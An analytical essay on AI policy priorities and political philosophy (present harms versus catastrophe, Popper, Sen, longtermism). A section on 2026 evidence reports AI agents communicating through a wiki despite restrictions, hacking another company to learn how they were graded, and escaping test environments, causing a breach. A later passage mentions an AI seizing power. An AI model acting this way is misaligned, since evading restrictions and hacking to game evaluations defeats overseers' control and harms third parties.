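Narayanan and Kapoor's strong answer to this kind of calculation is that nobody knows whether a given policy reduces the risk at all. Licensing developers of powerful AI might contain a dangerous system, but it might also concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on models with the same flaws. The table is useless if the post could raise the chance of disaster as easily as lower it.

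But they still think governments should act on the risk of catastrophes. They recommend measures that would help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports and more technical expertise in government. Most of these measures prepare for harms that haven't happened.

Timing is another reason to prepare despite uncertainty. The policy paper *Radical Optionality* accepts that uncertainty about the most advanced AI is "profound", but points out that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee it. If such AI might arrive within ten years, they can't wait until it exists to start. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* adds that a technology's effects needn't stay gradual just because they start that way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*,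 Narayanan and Kapoor concede an important exception to slow change. An attacker can start using a new system straight away, even if a hospital would take years to adopt it.

Some arguments for putting present harms first also depend on long forecasts. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy and that weaker democracies would fail to coordinate, leaving humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They may be right, but their account has at least as many uncertain steps as the stories they criticize. Anyone who rejects those stories as too speculative to guide policy would have to reject this one too.

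### A sceptical argument a year later

El Louadi's paper, dated 30 November 2025, makes an empirical case for disregarding predictions of catastrophe. He argued that they require an AI that keeps improving itself, becomes strategically aware and turns lethally against people in ways nobody can correct, and that researchers had observed none of these things. The events of 2026 are a test of how much that absence was worth:

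| What nobody had observed, according to El Louadi | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sustained self-improvement | METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, but AI agents still did badly at open-ended research |
| Autonomous strategic awareness | OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and hacked another company to learn how OpenAI was grading them |
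| Lethal misalignment that nobody can correct | None |

The evidence on the first row is mixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. They think AI is improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. So the self-improvement that El Louadi said was missing hasn't fully appeared, but AI is now speeding up its own development, which is a necessary step toward it.

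People still dispute how to describe the agents' behaviour. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) attacks a viral post in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. It quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who calls that language dangerously misleading. But Seth also says the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies need to massively improve how they test and contain them. A person can therefore reject the talk of civilizations and still treat the incident as a warning.

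El Louadi's evidence was also weaker than it looked in 2025. One of his graphs shows AI improving along a smooth line, with no sudden acceleration. He labels the line "observed", but he calculated it from the growth in computing power and a known rule for how much extra computing power helps, so it would have stayed smooth even if models had begun to redesign themselves. Another graph shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

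El Louadi acknowledged that his data couldn't rule out future acceleration, and wrote that scholars should assign a low probability to catastrophe "until" concrete evidence emerged. By that standard he should now raise his estimate, though nothing in 2026 shows that a catastrophe is likely.

More careful sceptics had already allowed for this possibility. In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his and Kapoor's framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. By November, he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani were starting a research organization that will, among other things, measure how close such a break is.

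The breach also shows a problem with judging success only by present harms. A model that escapes from a test environment without hurting anyone has created a risk but hasn't yet done any harm. A regulator who tracked only present harms would have had no reason to act on the escapes OpenAI saw in late May unless it could already identify a victim, and by the time Hugging Face became one, it was too late to prevent the breach.

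### What people can agree is bad

A Catholic and a libertarian can both support a ban on fake sexual images without agreeing on what an ideal society would be. The idea that people can unite against evils more easily than behind ideals has a long history in political philosophy, and Karl Popper is its best-known advocate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the argument is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this is why scholars as well as companies opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. The case for the bill didn't persuade anyone who doubted its unstated assumptions about AI.

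But this premise supports preventing extinction at least as well as it supports stopping present harms. Loi and colleagues themselves describe humanity's continued existence as a "low-disagreement" concern. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, even though people disagree about whether it is likely.

People argue more about whether some present harms are harms at all. Koçak and colleagues, who analyzed podcast guests' arguments, compared what Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman had said about AI companions. Huberman questioned whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people were hoping for, but he didn't dispute Kuyda's evidence that companions reduce loneliness. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs but disagreed, in part, about whether the change is desirable given its effect on stability. More data on loneliness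 or unemployment wouldn't settle either dispute.

Loi and colleagues anticipate some of this. They say that agreement about extinction creates an "illusion of neutrality", because it steers attention towards a danger everyone fears and away from questions that divide people, such as who controls AI and who bears its effects. They are right that agreeing on a danger doesn't settle who should bear the burden of averting it. But that is also true of deepfakes. Everyone in the dispute over Minnesota's ban could think the images are vile and still disagree about whether the state may outlaw the software.

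### Rights against future gains

Loi and colleagues have a deeper objection to adding up harms and benefits, which is that a large enough benefit will outweigh a violation of someone's dignity. They prefer theories in which basic rights act as "side-constraints", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. On this view, a company may not take a million people's medical records without their consent, even if the resulting model might cure a disease.

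That is a powerful argument against sacrificing people now for a splendid future. It is less helpful for deciding how a regulator should divide twelve posts, because a side-constraint only rules out certain actions. The man who makes a fake sexual image of a woman violates her rights, but a regulator doesn't violate them by assigning eight staff to preparedness.

The argument can use rights to justify spending decisions only if governments have a duty to protect people from one another. Most people accept this duty, since it is the reason for having police. But it also covers everyone a catastrophe might kill, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe within the next ten years would be people who are alive now. They have a right not to be killed, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

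A defender might answer that risking harm to someone isn't the same as violating their rights, since every driver puts pedestrians at slight risk without wronging them. But this reply works only for slight risks. Nobody would let a driver take a 1% chance of killing everyone in town, however urgent the journey. So a person who reasons from rights still needs to know roughly how large the risk from AI is, and must rely on the same shaky estimates as everybody else.

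It is less clear whether people who don't exist yet can have rights, because nobody can say who they will be. But someone who buries a bomb with a hundred-year timer surely wrongs the people it kills, even though none of them had been born when he buried it. Loi and colleagues accept that future individuals matter and that people today should try to leave them a decent world. But they reject calculations in which future people outweigh everyone alive because there are more of them.

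The premise is also about "gains", whereas a catastrophe is a loss. Most people think it is worse to take away a person's life or home than to fail to make them rich, so rights can reasonably protect people from being sacrificed for an ideal. Rights can't give the same protection against efforts to keep other people alive.

### A yardstick or the only goal

The modest claim needs much less from the five premises than the strong one does:

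| Premise | To make present harms a good yardstick | To make stopping them the only goal |
|---|---|---|
| People can identify present harms and who is responsible | Needed for the harms on the list | Needed for every harm that matters |
| Remedies can work within a decade | Needed, or the yardstick will show failure whatever anyone does | Needed |
| The far future is too uncertain to steer by | Not needed | Needed, and it must cover the next ten years too |
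| People agree more readily on what is bad | Helpful, because people have to accept the measure | Needed, but it would have to favour present harms over extinction |
| Future gains can't outweigh present rights | Not needed | Needed in an absolute form that also covers future losses |

The modest claim is well supported if a government chooses the harms carefully. The government can count victims of fraud and fake images, and can expect to reduce their number within ten years, without taking a position on AGI. It does need a separate way to check its preparations for catastrophe, because a count of current victims doesn't measure those preparations.

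The strong claim fails even if we grant all five premises. Doubts about the far future don't show that a catastrophe in 2032 is too uncertain to prepare for. Agreement about what is bad is a reason to prevent it. Rights that hypothetical gains can't outweigh might still have to be weighed against other people's rights not to be killed.

Someone could defend the strong claim by giving present harms lexical priority. A government would then have to put removing one more fake image ahead of halving the chance of a war that would kill millions. None of the critics asks for this. Loi and colleagues criticize frameworks that treat existential risk as categorically more important than present harms, and a rule that reversed the ranking would have the same fault.

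Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the strong claim too, although people on the present-harms side often welcome their work. As a review on the legal website Jotwell points out, their argument against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or environmental damage. But it also doesn't imply that governments should stop at such laws.

### Whether stopping harm is enough

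A different complaint is that halting harm is too small an aim, even for ten years. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, agree with most of the critics' list of harms, including exploited data workers, deepfakes and the growing power of large technology companies. But they want scientists not only to resist harmful uses but also to reform the industry, use AI to improve people's lives, and help universities, professional societies and democratic organizations prepare for its effects. Their examples of good uses include translation for indigenous African languages and marginalized sign languages, and software that helps lawmakers take account of many constituents' views.

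Schneier and Sanders fear that scientists who see AI only as a destructive force will treat it as a lost cause and leave others to shape it. They cite a 2023 survey of 232 scientists, in which concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one, but the survey doesn't show that worried scientists withdraw. Gebru and her co-authors were very worried, and they have spent years trying to change the industry. Schneier and Sanders plausibly claim that people need a positive vision to act, but they support this mainly with an analogy to climate campaigns and their own conversations.

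Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that if a government aims only to limit harm, success looks like nothing happening. Tang would rather build tools that measurably widen the common ground between people who disagree. Taiwan has used software that collects citizens' views and shows where they overlap, including for its work on deepfake rules. If such tools work, a country could record progress towards something good as easily as it counts victims. That would weaken one of the main reasons for measuring success by harm, though a government would have to take care that its measure of common ground didn't reward people for keeping quiet.

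Kapoor and colleagues worry that aiming only to stop harms would protect the status quo. They criticize people who treat existing professions and organizations as fixed and want to fit AI around them. They say delay can buy useful time, but preserving the status quo for its own sake impedes progress. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. A city that banned these safer cars after a fatal crash would have halted a present harm, but more of its residents might then die in ordinary cars.

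A defender of this measure can accept nearly all of this, because none of these writers asks for a blueprint of the ideal society. Translation, legal advice and safer roads are benefits that people could have within the decade, and counting victims doesn't capture them all, so a second measure is needed. The right measure also depends on who is being judged. A food safety agency has done its job if nobody gets poisoned, but people want more than that from their food, and they rely on farmers and cooks to provide it.

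Even the writers who supply the five premises want more than an end to harm. Gebru and colleagues wrote that "we should be building machines that work for us". Loi and colleagues hope that today's decisions will leave institutions able to face whatever future arrives, a task they call "no less ambitious" than the longtermists' own. A country could have very few victims of AI in 2036 because it was lucky or used little AI, and still lack such institutions.

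## Removing evils or aiming at an ideal in political philosophy

Much of the modern debate in political philosophy about whether to remove evils or pursue an ideal starts with Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher of science who was teaching in New Zealand when the Second World War broke out. There he wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he called his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He traced totalitarianism to Plato's design for a perfect city and argued that people should reform society one piece at a time.

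### Popper's case for piecemeal engineering

*Ideal and reality in society* (Popper, 1940), a lecture with an early version of the book's argument, begins with the case for the view Popper opposes, which he calls utopian engineering. On this view, rational action needs an aim, and partial aims are only steps towards an ultimate aim. Nobody can tell whether a step is a good one without knowing where it should lead, so a rational politician must draw up a blueprint of the ideal society before starting work. Popper considers this argument convincing, attractive and therefore dangerous.

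Popper's alternative, piecemeal engineering, is to find and fight the greatest and most urgent evils. A piecemeal reformer works on single institutions, such as health insurance, the courts or the schools. Popper objects to redesigning everything at once, but in a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* that Econlib quotes, he allows the reformer to "cherish some ideals" about society as a whole, as long as she pursues them through small adjustments and compares the results with what she expected.

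Part of Popper's case is moral. Perhaps nobody can make another person happy, but every generation, including the living, can demand that others not make them unhappy when they could avoid it. A politician who puts off helping people until the new society is ready ignores that demand. In *Utopia and Violence*, written soon after the Second World War, Popper said more bluntly that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations".

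Popper also thought people could agree about evils by talking to one another. Someone who is poor or ill can describe what it is like, and listeners will admit they wouldn't want to change places. An ideal society exists only in people's imaginations, and no experiment can prove one ideal better than another. If a government has to follow a single blueprint for decades, anyone who prefers a different one becomes an obstacle, and Popper expected the planners to end up silencing them.

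The rest of the case is that mistakes are harder to correct in a grand plan than in a small reform. If a new insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and the government can amend it. Nobody has experience of rebuilding a whole society, so the first attempt will contain many errors. These are hard to correct partly because the rebuilding inconveniences many people for years, so the planners have to ignore many complaints and will ignore justified ones too. People's ideals also change, so halfway through the work a new generation may want a different society, and the steps taken so far may have led away from it.

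Popper's opponents could point out that engineers design whole factories from blueprints. Popper answered that they can do so only because earlier engineers had already made the mistakes, one machine at a time.

These are powerful arguments against five-year plans and revolutions, but they don't rule out ambitious goals. Popper thought that institutions to prevent war between states were "not even a very difficult problem", and he listed war among the most pressing evils, alongside sickness and unemployment. In *Utopia and Violence* he feared that the new weapons might destroy civilization within a decade. For him, an urgent evil could be one that hadn't happened yet, so someone who wants to prevent a future catastrophe can be a piecemeal engineer.

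It is less clear how the reformer should decide which evil is most urgent. Popper argues against people with rival utopias that science can't choose between two ends. But a minister who spends money on unemployment instead of disease is choosing between ends too. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that the line between piecemeal and utopian engineering is hard to maintain for this reason. Popper needs people to be able to reason about ends as well as means, but his strict separation of facts from decisions leaves him unable to explain how they do it. The two methods probably differ in degree. People who could never agree on an ideal society can agree that unemployment and disease are both bad, but they may still disagree about how to divide the budget.

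### Suffering, happiness and the end of the world

Popper's preference for fighting evils also rests on the ethical claim that happiness and suffering are not symmetrical. Suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, he wrote, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. Utilitarians traditionally seek the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, which treats the two as opposite quantities on one scale. Popper instead proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all. In a passage that the historian Muriel Blaive quotes, he added that pleasure can't outweigh pain, especially when they belong to different people, and that people should share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, as equally as possible.

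The claim is most convincing when it compares different people. Suppose a town can either treat one resident's constant pain or give 10,000 others a slightly better firework display. If the town adds up enough small pleasures, they outweigh the resident's pain, but most people would think it monstrous to choose the fireworks. The claim is much weaker within a single life, since people train for marathons and go through childbirth because they expect the good to outweigh the pain. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the remark about a moral appeal in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* and doubts that anyone can defend the asymmetry coherently.

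The best-known objection to the view that only reducing suffering matters comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart's 1958 paper *Negative Utilitarianism*. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart takes it as obvious that this would be wicked. The same reasoning would excuse painless murder, and even some slightly painful murders, because a lifetime of toothache and illness usually involves more suffering than a quick stabbing.

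Knutsson found that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument three years earlier, against his own theory that no good can make up for certain evils.

Smart attacked a view that Popper didn't hold. Smart admits that Popper had two further principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny, and blowing up the world looks both intolerant and tyrannical. Smart replies that tyranny is wrong only because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there would be no long run after the explosion. But Popper listed these principles separately, so Smart is changing Popper's view rather than refuting it.

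Whether other versions escape depends on what they add to the aim of reducing suffering:

| Version | Does it favour painlessly destroying everyone? |
|---|---|
| Only suffering matters | Yes |
| No amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering | Yes, if any extreme suffering lies ahead |
| Suffering counts several times as much as happiness | Only if there is too little happiness to make up for it |
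| Reduce suffering, but never kill or tyrannize anyone | No |
| Governments should fight misery and leave happiness to private life | No, because it assumes that people go on living |

To illustrate the third version, suppose the future holds 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Someone who gives suffering five times the weight of happiness would keep the world going (1,000 against 500), but someone who gives it twenty times the weight would end it (1,000 against 2,000). The last version is close to what Popper recommends in *Utopia and Violence*, where he treats misery as a problem for public policy and leaves happiness to "our private endeavours".

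A rule against killing stops the ruler from using the weapon, but it gives him no reason to deflect an asteroid that would kill everyone painlessly. Adding early death to the list of evils doesn't give him a reason either. If humanity survives long enough, later generations will suffer more early deaths than there are people alive today, so a ruler who wanted to minimize early deaths would let the asteroid hit.

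He has a reason to deflect it only if he gives some weight to good lives or thinks he owes something to the particular people who are alive and want to stay alive. Popper wrote about the claims of "our fellow men", which fits the second option.

Utilitarianism that counts happiness has a problem similar to the one in Smart's example. It would require the ruler to kill everyone painlessly if he could replace them with enough happier people. The example counts against any theory that only adds up how well lives go, whether it gives more weight to happiness or to suffering.

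### Putting cruelty first

The political theorist Judith Shklar built her "liberalism of fear" around the greatest evil, whereas philosophers often build a political theory around the highest good. She did not try to add up suffering. Kaufmann explains in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar (1928–1992)* that she identified the greatest evil as "cruelty and the fear it inspires". In *Putting Cruelty First*, Shklar defines cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. Putting cruelty first means judging people by what they do to other creatures, whereas Christians traditionally ranked pride as the worst sin because it means rejecting God.

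Cruelty of this kind requires one person to have power over another. In *Putting Public Cruelty First*, Invernizzi (2026) argues that such cruelty becomes "public cruelty" when institutions make some people strong and others weak. A policeman can beat a prisoner because the state has given him a uniform, a locked cell and colleagues who will back him up. To prevent this, a government needs independent courts, limits on officials and safe ways for citizens to complain.

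Using Smart's painless weapon wouldn't be cruel by Shklar's definition, because it would cause no pain, and nobody would have time to be afraid if the ruler kept it secret. Her view still gives people a reason to oppose the ruler. She wanted a society in which nobody holds that kind of power over others, and a ruler who can end every life at will has more of it than any tyrant in history. She wasn't trying to minimize the total amount of cruelty, which destroying everyone would achieve.

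One complaint about the liberalism of fear is that it is complacent, because a country could stop torturing people and still leave them poor. Hall, in *Complacent and Conservative?*, considers this a misreading. There is good reason to agree with him, since a tenant who can lose her home for annoying her landlord has plenty to fear, as does a worker who would lose his family's health insurance along with his job. A government that took their fears seriously might have to change a great deal.

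Shklar's view also offers little guidance about earthquakes and epidemics, which nobody inflicts on purpose. In the same essay, she recalls someone who abhorred cruelty but refused to call it the worst evil, and she accepts that people who agree about right and wrong differ enormously in how they rank the vices. This concession weakens Popper's argument from agreement. He may be right that most people would list similar evils, but a government with limited money also has to rank them, and people agree much less about the ranking.

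### Comparing societies without a perfect one

Popper accepted that rational action needs an aim, but denied that it had to be a final one. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen went further, arguing that knowing the ideal is usually no help in choosing between real alternatives. *The Idea of Justice* (Sen 2008), a lecture that preceded his book of the same name, criticizes John Rawls and other philosophers for concentrating on what a perfectly just society would be like. Sen argues that people choosing between two policies need to know which is better, and that they can often find this out without knowing what would be best.

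Sen uses mountains as an analogy. Everest is the highest in the world, but nobody needs to know that to tell whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. His political example compares the United States at the time, when more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an otherwise identical country where everyone is insured. Neither is perfectly just, but the second is clearly better. Likewise, Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could oppose slavery in the eighteenth century without first working out how to end every other injustice.

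Sen argues that a description of the perfect society doesn't help people measure how far each real society falls short of it, because societies fall short in different ways. Suppose perfection is a score of 10 for liberty and 10 for equality. One country scores 9 and 5, and another scores 6 and 8, so both are 6 points short. If liberty counts double, the first country is closer to perfection (7 points short against 10). If equality counts double, the second is closer (8 against 11). People can't work out how much liberty is worth compared with equality just from knowing that perfection is 10 and 10.

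Sen admits that some comparisons have no answer, because people lack information or can't settle how to weigh different values, but he thinks a partial ranking is enough. A government can be sure that ending a famine is an improvement even if nobody can say whether it should then spend more on schools or on hospitals.

The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that Sen's analogy covers only half of the problem. A person can compare the heights of two smaller mountains without thinking about Everest, but if she wants to climb Everest, she needs to know which of them is on the way. Similarly, reforms that each improve on the present may lead away from the ideal or stop short of it. Simmons concluded that people need a theory of the ideal to judge whether a reform brings them closer to it.

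Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) gives a harder case, in which a society can become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for those that follow. Comparing today's options two at a time might never reveal such a choice. William MacAskill similarly worries in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that piecemeal engineering might encourage short-term wins at the expense of long-term flourishing.

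Simmons is right that the best next step can depend on where it leads, but that doesn't show that anyone needs to know what a perfect society is. Sen could compare whole routes instead of single steps. If one route leads to a fairly good society and stops there, and another leads to a much better one, people can prefer the second without knowing whether something even better exists. They need to predict where each route leads, which doesn't require a theory of the ideal.

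Foresight is also the weak point in Simmons's argument. Popper warned that when an ideal is very distant, it is hard to tell whether a step goes towards it or away from it. In *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, Carroll similarly argues that philosophers who treat the ideal as a target greatly underestimate how hard it is to work out what the target is and how to reach it. Nobody has ever seen a perfectly just society, and people best understand the societies most like their own.

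### When removing one evil makes things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem that is a problem for both sides. An ideally efficient economy must meet several conditions, such as that every price equals the cost of making one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of these conditions, meeting the others is generally no longer best. Economists call this the theory of the second best, because it concerns the best outcome available when the ideal can't be achieved.

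Suppose a single company makes all the paint in a town, and its factory pollutes the river. Buyers would pay $100 for the first tin and $1 less for each further tin. A tin costs $20 to make and causes $30 of damage to people downstream, so it is worth making only if a buyer values it at $50 or more. The ideal output is therefore 50 tins. The company makes the most profit by selling 40 tins at $60 each.

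If the government breaks up the monopoly, competition pushes the price down to $20 and sales rise to 80 tins, the last 30 of which do more harm than good. If it instead leaves the monopoly alone and taxes pollution at $30 a tin, the monopolist raises the price to $75 and sells only 25.

For an output of *Q* tins, the total benefit to everyone, after subtracting the cost of production and the damage to the river, is 50*Q* − *Q*²/2 dollars:

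| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| **No pollution tax** | $1,200 | $800 |
| **Pollution tax** | $938 | $1,250 |

When a monopolist pollutes a town, the two evils of monopoly and pollution partly cancel out, because the monopolist's high price holds down the pollution. Removing either evil alone makes the town worse off, but removing both makes it better off.

A piecemeal reformer who changed one institution at a time would try each reform, see it fail and perhaps give up on both reforms. An idealist who copied one feature of the perfect economy would do no better. Even if she knew for certain that the perfect economy has both competition and a pollution tax, she would still do damage by introducing either one first. Sen's approach still works in principle, since he would compare the whole town before and after each reform, but someone would have to estimate all the figures in the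 table.

The theorem doesn't imply that single reforms usually fail. If the factory didn't pollute, breaking up the monopoly would raise the total benefit from $2,400 to $3,200. Lipsey concluded that a reform's effect depends on what else is wrong at the time. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lipsey criticizes both general rules for piecemeal improvement and attempts to apply the rules of an ideal economy to a real one. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey rejects Ng's argument that governments that can't reach the best or second-best outcome should usually meet the ideal conditions wherever they can.

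Popper's reformer can reasonably avoid this problem by passing both reforms on the same day, which is still far from redesigning society. But she will learn less, because if something unexpected happens, she won't know which reform caused it.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from economics to moral and political principles. In a just society, for instance, people should answer truthfully when the police ask where their neighbours are, but if the police are hunting a persecuted family, truthful answers make things worse.

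### A safe step or a risky climb

Some arithmetic can help to show what divides Popper from Simmons. Suppose a society has a value of 50 on some scale of how well its people live. A modest reform would raise it to 60, where it would stay. A more radical change would first lower it to 45. With probability *p* it would then reach 80, and otherwise it would end at 20. If the dip to 45 is short enough to ignore, the expected value of the radical change is

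80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 60*p*.

This is more than 60 only if 60*p* is more than 40, so *p* has to be more than two thirds. With a 60% chance of success the expected value is 56, so the modest reform is better, but with a 75% chance it is 65, so the radical change is better. Making this comparison doesn't require knowing whether 80 is the best any society could achieve.

The dip matters more the longer it lasts. Suppose people care about the average value over a century, and the society spends the first 25 years at 45 before it learns whether the attempt has succeeded. The required chance of success rises from 67% to 75%. If the dip lasts more than about 57 years, even certain success leaves the century's average below 60. The average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. Someone who lives only during the dip gets 45 instead of 60 and never sees the 80. Popper thought no government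 could demand that sacrifice.

A person who thinks suffering matters more than happiness would also require a higher chance of success. If she counts every point lost below 50 as twice as important as a point gained above it, the radical change needs a 78% chance of success.

Popper would say that nobody could know that a plan to rebuild society had a 67% chance of success, let alone 78%, because there is too little experience to base the figure on. This seems right for a revolution, but less convincing for a large reform that other countries have already tried, such as introducing a national health service.

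Reversibility can change the answer completely. So far, a failed attempt has left the society at 20 for good. If people can recover from failure, they can afford to take the radical route at much worse odds:

| After a failed attempt | Final value | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| The society can't recover | 20 | More than 67% |
| It gets back to where it began | 50 | More than 33% |
| It gets back and then makes the modest reform | 60 | Any chance at all |

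(The table ignores the time and suffering that recovery would take.)

The modest reform may also be reversible or irreversible. In the original example, a society that moved to 60 had to stay there. Suppose it can instead move to 60, study the radical change until it knows whether the change would work, and proceed only if so. The expected value of waiting is 80*p* + 60(1 − *p*), which is higher than that of acting immediately unless success is certain. With an 80% chance of success, acting now is worth 68 and waiting is worth 76.

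Waiting is less valuable if people learn nothing from study. Popper's utopian opponents claimed that people could learn how a new society would work only from large experiments. If they were right, a society that waited at 60 would know no more after thirty years than at the start. Popper thought small experiments could provide most of that knowledge.

His assumption that small reforms are easy to correct is weaker, because a reform's size doesn't determine how easily it can be reversed. A country can introduce a large new tax and repeal it the following year. But if a town allows houses on the only strip of land where a railway could run, that small and useful change may prevent the railway from ever being built.

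## The case for pursuing ideal long-run outcomes

Some philosophers fear that humanity could use AI in ways that permanently close off a much better future. They want people to judge this decade's choices by their effects on the whole of the future. They have two aims, which *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calls "Surviving" and "Flourishing". The first is to make sure that humanity has a future, and the second is to make that future very good.

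Someone could spend a career working on human survival without having any opinion about flourishing. For example, an astronomer who helps deflect an asteroid gives people more centuries but doesn't need to know what they should do with them.

### Making sure there is a future

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for putting survival first in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argues from the number of people who could live in the future. If the Earth stayed habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time and each living for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) future lives. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of that value, so even a tiny cut in its probability is worth a great deal. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that a cut of "one millionth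 of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives).

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. People who follow it will work on avoiding such catastrophes and give little attention to how good the future is if none happens.

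Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that when a society decides how to spend money, or a person chooses a charity or a career, the best options are nearly always among those that do most for the far future, meaning from about a century from now onward. They also argue that these options do far more good after that point than before it. Both claims are about what people can expect when they choose, so a sensible plan that happens to fail doesn't refute them.

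Their first premise is that the expected number of future lives is vast. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they also consider 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for sceptics. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the lowest figure by assuming only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives a century. The higher figures depend on space travel or conscious AI. A 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by itself, so the largest future that someone takes at all seriously tends to determine the whole estimate.

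The next premise is that people can make a lasting difference, because some states of the world persist once entered. Extinction is the clearest example. Greaves and MacAskill also describe a superintelligent AI that seizes power, or that a dictator uses to stay in power. Such an AI wouldn't age and could copy itself, so it might enforce the same goals for as long as civilization lasted.

They also need these lasting benefits to be larger than anything the same money can achieve now. As a benchmark they use bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100:

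| Expected lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ lives lie ahead | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With the lowest estimate of the future's size, bednets easily beat asteroid detection and narrowly beat pandemic preparation. Only the estimate for AI still supports strong longtermism, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which looks cautious compared with most of the forecasts from 2026. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, though they say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates. The spending would have to be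 4,000 times less effective for bednets to match it, so the conclusion could hold even if the 1% is far too high. But it still depends on the spending reducing the risk rather than increasing it, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can take for granted.

The last premise is the moral claim that future lives count for about as much as present ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. Moral philosophers overwhelmingly reject discounting a life merely because it comes later.

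Some philosophers also deny that extinction is bad for people who will never exist, since nobody is there to be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this view doesn't undermine their AI examples, because there could be a huge population whether the ruling AI has good or bad goals. A person who sees no value in creating more happy people can still want whoever exists to live well, and so has a reason to care about flourishing as well as survival.

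Greaves and MacAskill move from what is best to what people ought to do. They think people should choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the choice violates no serious rights. They deny that a better distant future would have justified the guillotine. So their argument is about where money and careers should go, and it doesn't justify a government sacrificing people for the sake of their descendants.

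### Making the future very good

MacAskill later argued that longtermists had focused too much on survival. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which he wrote with Philip Trammell, treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two numbers. One is the probability that humanity survives this century, meaning that no catastrophe destroys nearly all future value. The other is the average value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

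MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one:

| | Survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival made certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| A slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| The best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

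Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% is therefore worth as much as removing every threat to survival. Raising it to 100% would add 72 percentage points of expected value, 36 times as much as making survival certain.

The multiplication is right, but the result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If a surviving future had half the possible value, perfecting it would be only four times as valuable as making survival certain. If it had 90% of that value, making survival certain would be more than twice as valuable as perfecting the future.

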